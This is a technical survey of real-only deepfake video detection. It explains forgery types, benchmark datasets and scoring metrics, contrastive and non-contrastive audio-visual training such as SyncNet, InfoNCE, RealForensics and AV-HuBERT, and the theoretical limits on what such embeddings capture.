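# Detecting synthetic video with audio-visual embeddings learned from real footage, and how far this transfers to new forgeries

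## Kinds of synthetic video and how detectors are scored

Synthetic video is footage that a neural network has generated or altered. *KoDF* (Kwon, You and colleagues, 2021) traces its common name, deepfake, to a Reddit user who wrote an early face-swapping program. People make deepfakes for parody and entertainment, but also to commit fraud, damage reputations and make politicians appear to say things they didn't. A detector is a program that assigns a clip a number called the fakeness score, which is higher for more suspect clips.

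Most detectors are supervised, meaning they learn from clips labelled real or fake. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* that such detectors tend to rely on the fingerprints of particular generators. Those fingerprints change when the forger changes tools. A real-only detector trains on genuine footage of people talking and learns how the sound of speech goes with the movement of a face. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces for pieces of sound or picture, with similar lists for related pieces. If the lists for a new clip's sound and picture do not fit together, the clip is suspect. Because the detector never trains on fakes, it cannot memorise the quirks of their generators, and the hope is that it will also work on new forgeries. How reasonable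 that hope is depends on what the forger did to the clip.

### Why sound and mouth go together

When someone speaks, the same movements of lips, jaw and tongue shape the sound and change the look of the face. Linguists call the units of speech sound phonemes, and the mouth shape that goes with a phoneme is a viseme. To say the p in "pat", a speaker has to close the lips, which appears in the picture as a shut mouth and in the sound as a very short silence before a burst. Different phonemes can look alike, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are almost the same on the lips. Others are hard to see, such as the k in "cat", which is made at the back of the mouth. Comparing sound with picture can therefore catch a closed mouth during an open vowel, but is unlikely to catch a forger who changes "bat" to "pat".

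Liu, She and colleagues (2024), in *Lips Are Lying*, illustrate the link between lip movement and speech with a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. In their genuine clip, energy rises in the middle and high frequencies when a woman starts to talk, then fades and shifts towards the lower ones. In their forged clip, there is strong high-frequency energy while the man is not speaking, and his lips open when the chart shows little energy. Head posture also moves with speech. Liu and colleagues warn that the link between speech and movement varies with a person's style of talking, which makes it hard to learn one model for everybody.

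When a forger changes only the audio or only the video, the two no longer come from the same event, and the forger has to recreate the match between them. Generators do this with uneven success. Liu and colleagues report that MakeItTalk, which animates a single photograph to fit a recording, is weak on sounds made with both lips and on fricatives (f, s and the like). Wav2Lip, which redraws the mouth in an existing video to suit new audio, is trained with a second network that judges whether lips and sound agree. This is a problem for detectors that check synchronisation (agreement in time between mouth movement and speech sound), because Wav2Lip is optimised for much the same quantity that they measure.

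### The forgery types

Researchers often sort clips by whether the video, the audio or both are fake. Smeu and colleagues use four labels: real video with real audio, real video with fake audio, fake video with real audio, and fake video with fake audio. These labels are useful but too coarse here, because a face swap and a lip-sync can both count as "fake video, real audio" even though they change the mouth in very different ways.

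| Forgery type | What the forger does | Stream altered | Should synchronisation break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Puts one person's face on another person's performance and keeps the sound | Picture | Hardly: the original speaker's mouth movements carry over |
| Lip-sync to new audio | Redraws the mouth of a real video to fit a different recording or a cloned voice | Picture, usually sound as well | Slightly: the generator aims for a match and leaves small errors |
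| Voice clone on real video | Lays synthetic speech over untouched pictures | Sound | Yes, unless someone retimes the sound to the lips |
| Short word-level edit | Replaces, inserts or deletes a word or two | Sound, picture or both, for a moment | Only inside the edit, and often faintly |
| Talking head from one photograph | Animates a still image to fit a recording | Whole picture; the sound may be real or cloned | Slightly at the lips; head movement may also fit the speech badly |
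| Fully generated video with its own sound | Produces picture and speech together from a text prompt | Both | Unclear: it depends on how well the generator has learned the tie |

Face swaps are the main difficulty for the whole approach because, as Kwon and colleagues explain, a swapped clip keeps the pose and expression of the original video and changes only the identity. Khalid, Tariq and colleagues (2021), in *FakeAVCeleb*, call their fakes with untouched sound perfectly lip-synced. That is slightly overstated, since a network that repaints a face can blur a lip closure, but any detectable error is a by-product. Voice cloning is at the other extreme. Khalid and colleagues transcribed each speaker's words, had a cloning tool read them in a copy of the speaker's voice, and laid the result over the original video. The words are the same but the timing is different, so the lips drift out of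 sync with the sound.

Fully generated video is the newest type, and the usual test sets barely cover it. Text-to-video models that also produce speech, such as Google's Veo 3, became widely available only in 2025. In these videos a single model generates both the sound and the picture, and there is no original recording for either to conflict with.

### The test sets

Five collections of clips recur throughout the literature. Who made the clips, and how, decides what a score on them means.

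FakeAVCeleb is built from 500 real English-language clips, one per celebrity and 7.8 seconds long on average, taken from VoxCeleb2, a collection of more than a million YouTube interview clips. Khalid and colleagues swapped faces with Faceswap and FSGAN, synced lips with Wav2Lip and cloned voices with SV2TTS. They also combined tools, for example by running Wav2Lip over a clip whose face they had already swapped. Of the fakes, 500 have only fake audio, 9,000 have only fake video, and 10,000 have both.

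KoDF is a Korean counterpart with 403 participants, nearly all of them Korean, who filmed themselves or were filmed in a studio. Kwon and colleagues made the fakes with three face-swapping programs (FaceSwap, DeepFaceLab and FSGAN), one model that transfers motion from a driving video, and two models driven by audio. All the sound is genuine. The audio-driven models made only 18,370 of the fakes, about a tenth, and nearly all of those came from Wav2Lip. Participants had to refilm real clips whose sound and picture were out of sync, and raters checked the fakes for the same fault before accepting them. The set therefore leans towards fakes whose lip movements match the sound, which makes it a hard test for detectors that rely on mismatch.

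*AV-Deepfake1M* (Cai, Hayat and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset built around small edits to clips from VoxCeleb2. ChatGPT replaced, inserted or deleted words in each transcript to reverse its meaning, making one change for every ten seconds of video or fraction of that. VITS or YourTTS then generated the new words in the speaker's voice, and TalkLip redrew the lips. Where only the audio is fake, the team still stretched or squeezed the real frames to the length of the new audio, and generated closed-mouth frames for inserted words. Twenty-five participants with experience of video manipulation classified 69% of the clips correctly, compared with 84% for an older dataset of the same kind. A successor, *AV-Deepfake1M++* (2025), adds two newer lip-sync generators, LatentSync and Diff2Lip, and the kinds of distortion found in real-world clips.

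Published descriptions of AVLips disagree about its size and generators. Liu and colleagues describe up to 340,000 samples made with MakeItTalk, Wav2Lip, TalkLip and SadTalker. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) counts 3,396 real and 4,206 forged videos and names only Wav2Lip and MakeItTalk. The larger figure possibly counts short windows cut from the videos, though nobody states this. Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating self-supervised representations for audio-visual deepfake detection*, give a size that matches the smaller count but list all four generators. The released labels give only real or fake, so a score on AVLips cannot show which generator caused a detector's errors.

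*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) differs from all of these because its fakes were already in circulation. It contains clips that social media users, journalists and the public flagged or submitted for checking in 2024, drawn from 88 websites. With the audio included, it spans 52 languages, although 79% of it is in English. Nobody knows which generators made the fakes.

Its labellers treated agreement between mouth and sound as a primary sign of authenticity. They labelled a clip fake if the lips roughly followed the sound but lacked crispness. However, they labelled a clip real even if the lips were completely out of step, provided they found the original and confirmed that someone had dubbed it. A detector that ranked clips by synchronisation alone would rate that dubbed clip as more suspicious than many of the fakes.

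| Test set | Real clips | Fake clips | Share of fakes | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 500 | 19,500 | 97.5% | Faceswap, FSGAN, Wav2Lip, SV2TTS |
| KoDF | 62,166 | 175,776 | 74% | FaceSwap, DeepFaceLab, FSGAN, First Order Motion Model, ATFHP, Wav2Lip |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 286,721 | 860,039 | 75% | TalkLip, VITS, YourTTS |
| AVLips | 3,396 | 4,206 | 55% | Wav2Lip, MakeItTalk; by most accounts also TalkLip and SadTalker |
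| Deepfake-Eval-2024 (video) | 1,072 | 964 | 47% | Unknown |

Researchers rarely use these sets whole. Boldisor and colleagues, for instance, cut the Deepfake-Eval-2024 videos into single-speaker segments, which gave them a test set of 70 real and 507 fake segments (88% fake). Some of the sets also have accidental differences between real and fake videos, such as a brief silence at the start of the fakes.

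### AUC and average precision

Accuracy, the percentage of clips a detector classifies correctly, is misleading when most clips are fake. One detector that Cai and colleagues trained reached 75% accuracy on AV-Deepfake1M, the same score a program would get by labeling every clip fake.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real clip. Suppose a detector gives three fakes the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real clips 0.6 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A value well under 50% means that real clips tend to get higher fakeness scores than fakes, which can happen to a synchronisation detector if the fakes are better synchronised than the real clips.

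Average precision (AP) is calculated from the clips ranked by score. Suppose the five clips rank as fake, fake, real, fake, real. The shares of fakes among the clips up to and including each fake are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and AP is their average, 92%. A detector that guesses gets an AP of roughly the share of fakes in the set, here 60%.

AP can mislead because its floor changes with the mix of real and fake clips. If we replace each fake with ten that score about the same and keep the two real clips, the detector is no better and its AUC is still 83%, but its AP rises to about 99%, against a floor of 94%. On the whole of FakeAVCeleb the floor is 97.5%, so an AP of 98% there is barely better than chance. The floor also differs between forgery types in the same set. In FakeAVCeleb it is 50% for voice clones on real video, which are as numerous as the real clips, and 95% for fakes with both streams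 altered.

AUC can hide a detector's failure on a rare type of fake, because over a mixed test set it is an average of the AUCs for each type, weighted by how many clips each type has. Voice clones on real video make up under 3% of FakeAVCeleb's fakes, so a detector could guess at random on them, rank everything else perfectly, and still score almost 99%. AUC is also noisy on small test sets. With 70 real segments, an AUC of around 70% has a margin of error of about six or seven points either way. Finally, AUC does not determine what threshold should separate real from fake. If one upload in a thousand is fake, a threshold that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips will produce more than fifty false alarms for each fake found.

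### What "unseen" can mean

Claims that a detector works on "unseen" forgeries can rest on several quite different tests. The weakest test randomly splits one dataset into training and test clips, so every kind of fake in the test clips also appears in training. Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025) point out in *DeepFake Doctor* that supervised detectors typically do very well on this test, and that the result reveals little about how well they detect new fakes.

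A stricter test is to train a detector on the output of some generators and test it on the output of another, but the held-out generator's output can still leak into the training data. Klemt and colleagues found that the usual protocol on FakeAVCeleb held out Wav2Lip clips with real sound but left Wav2Lip clips with cloned sound in the training data, so the detector had already trained on mouths generated by the same tool. The protocol also omitted face swaps with their original sound, in which the lips should still match the audio. Klemt and colleagues instead treat Wav2Lip clips with real and cloned sound as one method and hold them out together. Some leakage remains because face swaps that Wav2Lip also processed are counted under the face-swapping tool and stay in the training data.

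Detectors can also be tested on a type of forgery they weren't trained on. Klemt and colleagues divide video fakes into lip synthesis, which alters only the lip area, and face animation, which alters the entire face, then train on one type and test on the other. When they hold out lip synthesis, they remove every clip processed with Wav2Lip from the training data, including face swaps that were also processed with it.

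When researchers test a detector on a new dataset, they often use only fakes made with a tool that both datasets share. FakeAVCeleb and KoDF, for example, both include Wav2Lip fakes. Such a test measures how well the detector handles new faces, lighting and recording equipment, but not new forgery methods. A change of language usually comes with a change of dataset, as it does with KoDF, so the two effects are hard to separate.

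A detector trained only on real footage has seen no fakes from any tool, so its training data differ from the test data mainly in the real footage. A network that has learned from English speech may flag genuine Korean speech, or a genuine dubbed interview, because it differs from the training footage. The real test clips can also come from collections already used in training. AV-HuBERT, a network that learns speech and lip movement together and that several detectors build on, was trained on VoxCeleb and on LRS3, a lip-reading collection. Boldisor and colleagues list VoxCeleb2 as the source of FakeAVCeleb's real clips and LRS3 as one source of those in AVLips.

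## Training on matching sound and picture from real footage

A real-only detector's abilities all come from how its network learned from genuine footage. That footage needs no manual labels. Sound and picture from the same moment of a clip form a positive pair, and a program can make almost unlimited negative pairs by shifting the audio track or using audio from another clip. Engineers first trained networks this way to correct television broadcasts in which the voice was out of sync with the lips. Deepfake researchers later adopted the method, along with some of its faults.

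### From a clip to a grid of scores

Chung and Zisserman described SyncNet, the network that most later work starts from, in *Out of time* (2016). They gathered several hundred hours of BBC News, split it into shots, tracked the face in each shot and threw out any clip with more than one face, because they couldn't tell who was speaking. SyncNet takes in 0.2 seconds at a time. The picture input is five greyscale frames of the mouth, each 111 pixels square. The sound input is 13 numbers for every hundredth of a second, which describe how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies.

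Researchers differ on how much of the face to keep. *ModEFormer* (Gupta, Tripathi and Jang, 2023) uses the lower half. *Leveraging Real Talking Faces via Self-Supervision for Robust Forgery Detection* (Haliassos, Mira and colleagues, 2022) uses the whole face and a full second of video, to include the eyes, brows and expression. A wide crop gives the network more evidence about speech than a tight crop, which shows little besides the lips, but it also includes more information unrelated to speech, such as the lighting.

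Each stream then goes through its own encoder, a network that turns a window of sound or picture into an embedding. Both encoders produce embeddings of the same length (256 numbers in SyncNet), so they can be compared directly. SyncNet uses the distance between them, with a smaller distance meaning a better match. Gupta and colleagues use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the embeddings and runs from −1 to 1, with a higher value meaning a better match. Comparing every audio window with every video window in a clip with 50 of each gives a grid of 2,500 scores. The positive pairs lie on the diagonal, and all other pairs are negative.

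With separate encoders, scoring a large grid takes little compute, since a hundred windows of each kind need two hundred encoder runs and yield ten thousand scores. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Audio-Visual Synchronisation in the Wild*, instead fed both streams into one transformer, a network whose attention layers compare every part of the input with every other part. Such a network can pick out a brief informative moment in a long clip, but every pair of audio and video windows needs its own run. Chen and colleagues report that their simplest version used so much memory that few negatives fitted into each training step, which reduced accuracy. Gupta and colleagues kept the streams separate for this reason.

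In the usual test, these networks choose among 31 alignments of the audio with a video clip, from 15 frames early to 15 frames late. A choice within one frame of the true alignment counts as correct, so random guessing scores 9.7%. On LRS2, a lip-reading dataset taken from British television, Gupta and colleagues' network scores 94.5% with five frames of video, compared with 91.9% for the joint transformer and 75.8% for SyncNet. With 15 frames (0.6 seconds), the first two both score almost 100% and SyncNet scores 96.1%.

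### From a margin to InfoNCE

SyncNet's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

E = 1/(2N) · Σ [ y·d² + (1 − y)·max(m − d, 0)² ]

Here the sum runs over all N pairs. For each pair, d is the distance between the audio embedding and the video embedding, and y is 1 for a positive pair and 0 for a negative one. The margin m is a distance that the researcher sets beforehand. A positive pair adds d², so training pulls its two embeddings together. A negative pair adds something only while d is less than m, so training pushes its embeddings apart only until they reach the margin. With a margin of 1, a negative pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.36 to the sum, and one at 1.3 adds nothing.

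Chung and Zisserman had tried training a network to classify pairs as "in sync" or "out of sync", but could not get it to converge. Korbar, Tran and Torresani (2018), in *Cooperative Learning of Audio and Video Models from Self-Supervised Synchronization*, had the same difficulty and returned to the margin-based loss. But the margin has to be tuned by hand, and the loss treats each pair separately, so it doesn't compare the true partner with the alternatives, as the network must do later to find the right offset.

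*Perfect match* (Chung, Chung and Kang, 2018) kept SyncNet's inputs and layers and changed little besides the training task. It trained the network to pick the audio that matched a video clip from 40 candidates in the same face track. Accuracy with five video frames rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. SyncNet had also taken its negative examples from the same track, so the gain must come from comparing many candidates at once.

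Most later synchronisation networks do this with InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for predicting the next stretch of a signal from what came before. For one audio frame and a set of candidate video frames it reads

L = −log [ exp(s(a, v⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, vₖ)/τ) ]

Here a is the audio embedding, v⁺ is the embedding of the video frame from the same moment, and vₖ is each candidate frame's embedding, including v⁺. The function s scores how well a pair aligns, and the temperature τ sets how strongly differences in score affect the result. The exponentials make every score positive, and dividing by their sum turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true match's probability, averaged over all the audio frames. Some researchers instead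 fix the video and draw the candidates from the audio, leaving the formula otherwise unchanged.

Suppose five candidate video frames score 4, 2, 1, 0 and −1 against one audio frame, with τ at 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which sum to 66.1. If the frame that belongs with the audio is the one that scores 4, its probability is 54.6/66.1 = 0.83 and the loss is 0.19. If the matching frame scores only 1 and the other scores stay the same, the sum falls to 14.2, the probability falls to 2.72/14.2 = 0.19, and the loss rises to 1.65. That is slightly worse than the loss from giving all five frames the same score, which is log 5, or 1.61.

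Training pushes down each wrong candidate's score in proportion to the probability the network assigns to it, so candidates the network already rejects have little effect on what it learns. In the bad case, the frame that scores 2 has a probability of 0.52 and gets most of the correction, while the frame at −1 has a probability of 0.03 and gets hardly any.

Temperature matters most when the score is a cosine. Gupta and colleagues set it to 0.1, which expands the score's range from −1 to 1 into −10 to 10. Without this scaling, even a perfect network that scored the true partner 1 and the other 30 candidates −1 would give the true partner a probability of only 0.20, and the loss would keep adjusting embeddings that were already correct.

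The score function also has to let sound and picture interact. Smeu and colleagues train their detector's alignment score with InfoNCE over 30 neighbouring video frames, using a small four-layer network to score each pair of embeddings. When they replaced the network with a single linear layer, the detector did no better than guessing. A linear layer adds an audio term to a picture term, and because the audio term is the same for every candidate frame, it cancels out of the InfoNCE fraction. The layer can then only learn to score some video frames higher than others, whatever the sound.

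### Choosing the negatives

Van den Oord and colleagues proved that, with perfect training, the exponential of the score is proportional to p(v|a)/p(v), where p(v|a) is the probability of a video frame given the sound and p(v) is its probability in the pool that supplies the negatives. What the score measures therefore depends on the pool. If the pool holds clips of many people, a frame of a woman's mouth is much more likely given a woman's voice than in the pool as a whole, and this alone raises the score. If the pool holds only other moments of the same clip, the speaker, room and lighting are equally likely in both terms and cancel out, leaving timing and the content of the speech.

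They also showed that the logarithm of the number of candidates, minus the loss, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two signals, which is how much one tells us about the other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that the loss is not a valid estimate of mutual information, though people often treat it as one. They built a corrected version that estimates mutual information accurately, but its embeddings were no more useful in later tasks. The training is useful because it learns the ratio, which depends on the pool of candidates.

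The choice of mismatched training pairs, or negatives, matters because most forgeries keep the original person and setting. A lip-sync fake made from a politician's own interview and a good clone of his voice passes any test of whether that kind of voice goes with that kind of face. Chung and Zisserman shifted the audio within the same clip by up to two seconds so that SyncNet would learn alignment instead of the speaker. *Self-Supervised Video Forensics by Audio-Visual Anomaly Detection* (Feng, Chen and Owens, 2023) does the same with shifts of up to 15 frames either way. Detectors that look for a stranger's voice deliberately choose their negatives by identity.

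Korbar and colleagues compared ways of choosing negatives, which are mismatched pairs of sound and picture. They trained on Kinetics, a collection of short clips of human actions. Easy negatives paired sound and picture from different videos, while hard negatives took both from the same video, at least half a second apart.

| Negatives during training | Accuracy at telling matched from mismatched |
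|---|---|
| Other videos only, 90 epochs | 69.0% |
| 75% other videos, 25% same video, 90 epochs | 58.9% |
| Same video only, 90 epochs | 52.3% |
| Other videos for 50 epochs, then the 75/25 mix | 78.4% |
| Other videos for 50 epochs, then same video only | 65.7% |

Using hard negatives from the start nearly ruined the training, but adding them late produced the best network. The table understates their benefit because its accuracies come from a test with only easy mismatches. When Korbar and colleagues added hard mismatches to the test, their network scored 70%, while an earlier network trained only on negatives from other videos dropped from 74% to 57%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier network saw only a single still frame and could hardly have judged timing however it was trained.

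The table's results do not carry over to talking faces. Gupta and colleagues started with only same-clip negatives, two for each positive, and their network learned without difficulty, reaching 88.3% from five frames on LRS3. SyncNet and the network of Chung and colleagues also used only same-clip negatives. Starting with these negatives probably works for faces because a talking mouth gives evidence about timing several times a second. A video of somebody chopping wood gives it only now and then, so a network trained from scratch rarely encounters it.

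Gupta and colleagues then added easy negatives in a second stage, using the audio of all the other clips in the batch (the set of examples the network handles in one training step). This was the opposite order from Korbar and colleagues. With 100 clips and 11 hard negatives each, every video would get 99 × 12 = 1,188 easy negatives. Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 90.9%, but the second stage also changed how they filled the batch and gave the network more training, so the gain can't all be attributed to the easy negatives. Using more hard negatives per clip helped up to 11 and then hurt, because memory is limited and each extra one leaves less room for a variety of clips.

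The original InfoNCE experiments include a similar comparison for sound alone. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on read English speech, then tested how accurately a linear probe, a single linear layer on frozen embeddings, could identify the phoneme being spoken. The probe was 64.6% accurate with negatives from many speakers and 65.5% with negatives from the same speaker. When the negatives excluded the current recording, accuracy dropped to 57.3% with many speakers but fell by less than a point with one speaker. When a network can reject most candidates by voice, training does less to make it learn what is being said.

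It is less clear how close in time a negative can be to the correct match. Korbar and colleagues also tried "super-hard" negatives, in which the audio partly overlaps the right moment, and found them harmful at every stage. Feng and colleagues, however, trained their network well with five-frame windows and candidates one frame apart, so that neighbouring windows share four of their five frames. They used lip-reading footage and a loss that ranks candidates, while Korbar and colleagues used general video and a margin-based loss. None of the studies in this group varied the footage or the loss while keeping the other fixed.

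Makers of synthetic video have since adopted training that moves from easy to hard examples. *SyncDPO* (2026) describes training a model to generate video and sound together by showing it better and worse examples. Early in training, the worse examples have their sound replaced. Later ones keep the right sound but have its timing stretched, which is harder to notice. A generator trained this way will make fewer of the errors that a synchronisation network detects.

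### Silence, shifted footage and compression

Same-clip negatives cause a problem when the speaker pauses. If a speaker is silent with a closed mouth for a second, every video window in that second fits every audio window equally well, but the loss treats only one audio window as correct for each video window. Suppose that three of the five candidates in the earlier example lie in the same pause, including the true partner. The best the network can do is give each of the three a probability of one third, which results in a loss of 1.10 even though the network has made no mistake. Researchers call these wrongly penalized pairs false negatives. Training on them also rewards the network for telling the silent windows apart by something else, such as a flicker in the background noise.

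Chung and Zisserman found that in 81% of cases, SyncNet could correct the timing from a single 0.2-second sample closely enough that a person could not detect the error. This rose to more than 99% when they averaged over a clip. They attributed the difference partly to samples in which nobody speaks, and Chung and colleagues say the same of their own network. Both teams dealt with this by averaging at test time, but neither measured how much the silent windows had harmed training.

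Real footage can also be out of sync. Chung and Zisserman's BBC material included dubbed interviews and late sound, so they trained SyncNet once on everything, used it to discard positive pairs whose distance was above a threshold, and trained it again on the rest. For *LRW-1000* (2018), a lip-reading collection, researchers used SyncNet to line up sound and picture, and shifted the video by hand where the measured gap was more than seven frames or the results were inconsistent. Pruning by distance is sensible, but it may also remove genuine people who mumble or barely move their lips, and a detector trained only on real footage without such people is more likely to call them fake.

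A small, constant shift between sound and picture is harder to notice. Gupta and colleagues trained one network on LRS2 and another on LRS3, which comes from TED talks, and ran each on the other's test clips. The LRS2 network most often placed the sound of LRS3 clips one frame off, and the LRS3 network was off by one frame in the other direction on LRS2 clips. On a third collection, VoxCeleb2, the LRS3 network found no offset and the LRS2 network again found one frame. Gupta and colleagues concluded that LRS2 is probably out of sync by one frame, or 0.04 seconds. Viewers would not notice this shift, since they only start to notice an error when the sound is about 0.045 seconds early or 0.125 seconds late. But it lowered the LRS3 network's score on the LRS2 test clips, which rose from 88.3% to 91.4% after they moved the audio by one frame.

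A network trained on footage with a constant offset between sound and picture learns that offset as normal. Feng and colleagues point out that ordinary online videos often have a constant offset of a few frames from recording or encoding, so they don't treat a video as fake just because it is out of sync.

The least visible failure comes from compression. Video files store some frames whole and record the others as changes. In the older MPEG-4 Part 2 format, the widely used program ffmpeg by default stores one whole frame in every twelve, which leaves a faint regular pattern in the picture. Compressed sound also carries traces. If a network can infer from these traces that the picture window starts 2.0 seconds into the file and the sound window at 2.4 seconds, it can subtract to get the offset without using any speech.

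A simple way to check for this is to take a random five-second excerpt from a ten-second clip and train a small network to predict where the excerpt began, choosing among 50 start times a tenth of a second apart. The content of the excerpt doesn't reveal its start time, so a network using only that content should be right 2% of the time and have the right answer among its top five predictions 10% of the time.

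| Format | Right at first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Video, MPEG-4 Part 2 | 27.2% | 77.1% |
| Video, H.264 | 2.5% | 11.9% |
| Video, ProRes (each frame compressed separately) | 2.7% | 13.4% |
| Sound, AAC at 44,100 samples a second | 86.7% | 100% |
| Sound, AAC at 22,050 | 23.0% | 74.3% |
| Sound, AAC at 16,000 | 6.3% | 19.3% |
| Sound, uncompressed at 22,050 | 2.9% | 14.6% |

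In the audio rows, the sound was random noise with no content to learn from, yet a network could still place the excerpt almost every time. It is unknown why AAC, the usual format for sound on YouTube, makes this possible. The practical advice is to use H.264 for the picture and 16,000 samples a second for the sound, although 6.3% is still three times chance.

Many training collections come from YouTube, so the cue is probably present in much of the raw material. Feng and colleagues convert their audio to 16,000 samples a second. This isn't the same precaution, because the noise in the test was already at that rate before compression, and lowering the rate of a file that AAC has already compressed may leave some of the trace behind. It is also unclear how much any particular synchronisation network relies on the cue, since the test shows only that the cue is available. A detector that did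 rely on it could flag a genuine clip just because someone had saved it again in another format.

### Matched embeddings without negatives

Contrastive training, strictly speaking, lowers the score of mismatched (negative) pairs. SyncNet does this with its margin and InfoNCE with its sum over candidates. Two other families of methods also align the embeddings of sound and picture, but without negative pairs.

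RealForensics, a method from Haliassos and colleagues, adapts BYOL, a method for learning from images. Each stream has two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The video student learns to predict the embedding that the audio teacher produces at the same moment, and the audio student does the same for the video teacher. All embeddings have length 1, so the loss for each frame in each direction is 1 minus the cosine between prediction and target. Gradients update only the students. After each step, each teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards its student's, so the targets change slowly.

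Without negatives, the loss would be zero if all four networks gave the same embedding for every input, which is called representation collapse. To prevent this, each student has an extra piece, the predictor, that its teacher lacks, and the training signal flows only through the student. BYOL needed the predictor to avoid collapse, and Haliassos and colleagues observed the same in their version. They also blank out random patches and stretches of the students' input so that a student can't rely on the mouth alone.

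Haliassos and colleagues avoided negatives because they wanted to keep everything the two streams share, including identity and emotion as well as the words, since a forgery could disturb any of it. Same-clip negatives cancel whatever stays constant through a clip, as the ratio above shows, and that includes who is speaking. Without negatives, however, nothing in the loss trains the network to give a mismatched pair a low score. Feng and colleagues took a model of this kind, named it AVBYOL, and used the similarity between its embeddings to flag fakes in FakeAVCeleb. Its average AUC over the categories with altered video was 59.2%, against 94.5% for their own system, which starts from an InfoNCE network. Their system also has a second stage and different training footage, so the loss accounts for only part of the gap. Feng and colleagues call AVBYOL contrastive, but it is non-contrastive,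 the term Haliassos and colleagues use for their own method.

BRAVEn, a 2024 method for lip reading and speech recognition, belongs to the same family. It extends RAVEn, in which student networks receive input with stretches blanked out and predict the output of slowly updated teacher networks that receive the complete input. The video student predicts only the audio teacher's output, while the audio student predicts the output of both teachers, because sound carries more information about speech than lip movements do. BRAVEn doesn't use negatives either, so it isn't contrastive.

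AV-HuBERT reaches a similar result by a different method. It first sorts short frames of speech into clusters of similar sounds, which gives every moment of the footage a cluster number. The network then receives sound and picture with parts masked out and predicts the cluster numbers at the masked moments. After a round of training, the network's own embeddings are used to sort the footage into better clusters, and training starts again with the new numbers. Training sometimes leaves out the sound or the picture entirely, so the finished network accepts either one alone, and both lead towards the same cluster numbers.

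The loss in AV-HuBERT, like InfoNCE, is the negative logarithm of a probability, but the method isn't contrastive. InfoNCE spreads the probabilities over other moments of footage, which act as negatives, whereas AV-HuBERT spreads them over a fixed list of clusters and never pushes one embedding away from another. Collapse is less of a danger because the cluster numbers stay fixed during each round, and a network that gave the same output for every input would predict them badly.

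Predicting the same cluster doesn't force the two embeddings to be close, and it gives little information about offsets of a frame or two. So Smeu and colleagues use both kinds of training. They run AV-HuBERT twice on each clip, once with the picture masked and once with the sound masked, which gives 1,024 numbers per stream for each frame, at 25 frames a second. They freeze this network and train only the small alignment network on top, using the InfoNCE-style loss and 45,000 real clips. The AV-HuBERT they start from had also been trained to read lips on LRS3, using transcripts. Their detector is therefore real-only in that it never trained on a fake, but its training did use human labels.

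## What the learned embeddings contain and what they leave out

A detector can use only the information in its embeddings. Training for agreement between sound and picture favours what the two streams share, which includes the words, their timing and perhaps the speaker's identity. A face swap leaves blending marks, faint seams where the new face meets the old skin, but these appear only in the picture. Cloned speech contains noise from the vocoder, the program that turns a synthesiser's output into a sound wave, and that noise is only in the audio. The training loss doesn't reward keeping either one. If the embeddings lose these marks, a detector has little else to find in a face swap that keeps its original sound.

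### The argument from shared information

Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, put the argument in a simple form. They divide the picture X¹ into a part X_S that the sound also contains and a part that only the picture contains, and they divide the sound X² in the same way. If the three parts are statistically independent, then

I(X¹; X²) = H(X_S)

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy, the amount of information in the shared part. Suppose the mouth is in one of eight equally likely positions, which can be determined from the sound, and the scene has one of sixteen equally likely kinds of lighting, which cannot. The picture then holds 3 + 4 = 7 bits, but only the 3 bits for the mouth position count towards the mutual information. Contrastive training optimizes a lower bound on the mutual information, so the best achievable result is the same whether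 or not the embeddings record the lighting.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Factorized Contrastive Learning*, work out what this costs in a later task. Let Y be the thing to predict, here whether a clip is real or fake. Then

I(X¹, X²; Y) = I(X¹; X²; Y) + I(X¹; Y | X²) + I(X²; Y | X¹)

The first term on the right is the information about Y that the streams share. Each other term is the information about Y that one stream adds once the other is known. Liang and colleagues prove that ideal contrastive embeddings keep the shared term and lose the rest. If the only evidence of forgery is a seam in the picture, these embeddings lose that evidence. Earlier theory, such as *Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (2020), proved that contrastive embeddings predict well when the two streams hold redundant information about Y. That assumption is reasonable when Y is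 the words spoken, but not when predicting Y depends on finding a seam in the picture.

The proofs require embeddings that contain only shared information, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. An encoder that copied its whole input, including the lighting, would also keep all the shared information. Liang and colleagues explicitly assume that the embeddings contain only shared information. Choi and Kwak infer this from the optimum of the loss, but it doesn't follow.

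The split also works badly when the sign of forgery is a mismatch between streams. Suppose the sound and the mouth are each "open" or "closed" at random, and a clip is fake exactly when they differ. Neither stream alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it, giving 1 bit. In the formula, each one-stream term is 1 bit and the shared term is −1 bit. By the theorem, the embeddings would then contain −1 bit of information about the label, which is impossible. The theorem's assumption fails here, because an embedding that records only whether the mouth is open is very informative about the label once the sound is known. The predicted loss therefore applies to seams and vocoder noise, but not to the mismatches that a synchronisation detector relies on.

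Training only on real footage adds a complication that this theory does not cover. Real footage contains no seams, so training neither creates nor removes a response to them. The network's reaction to a seam therefore depends on visual features it learned for other reasons.

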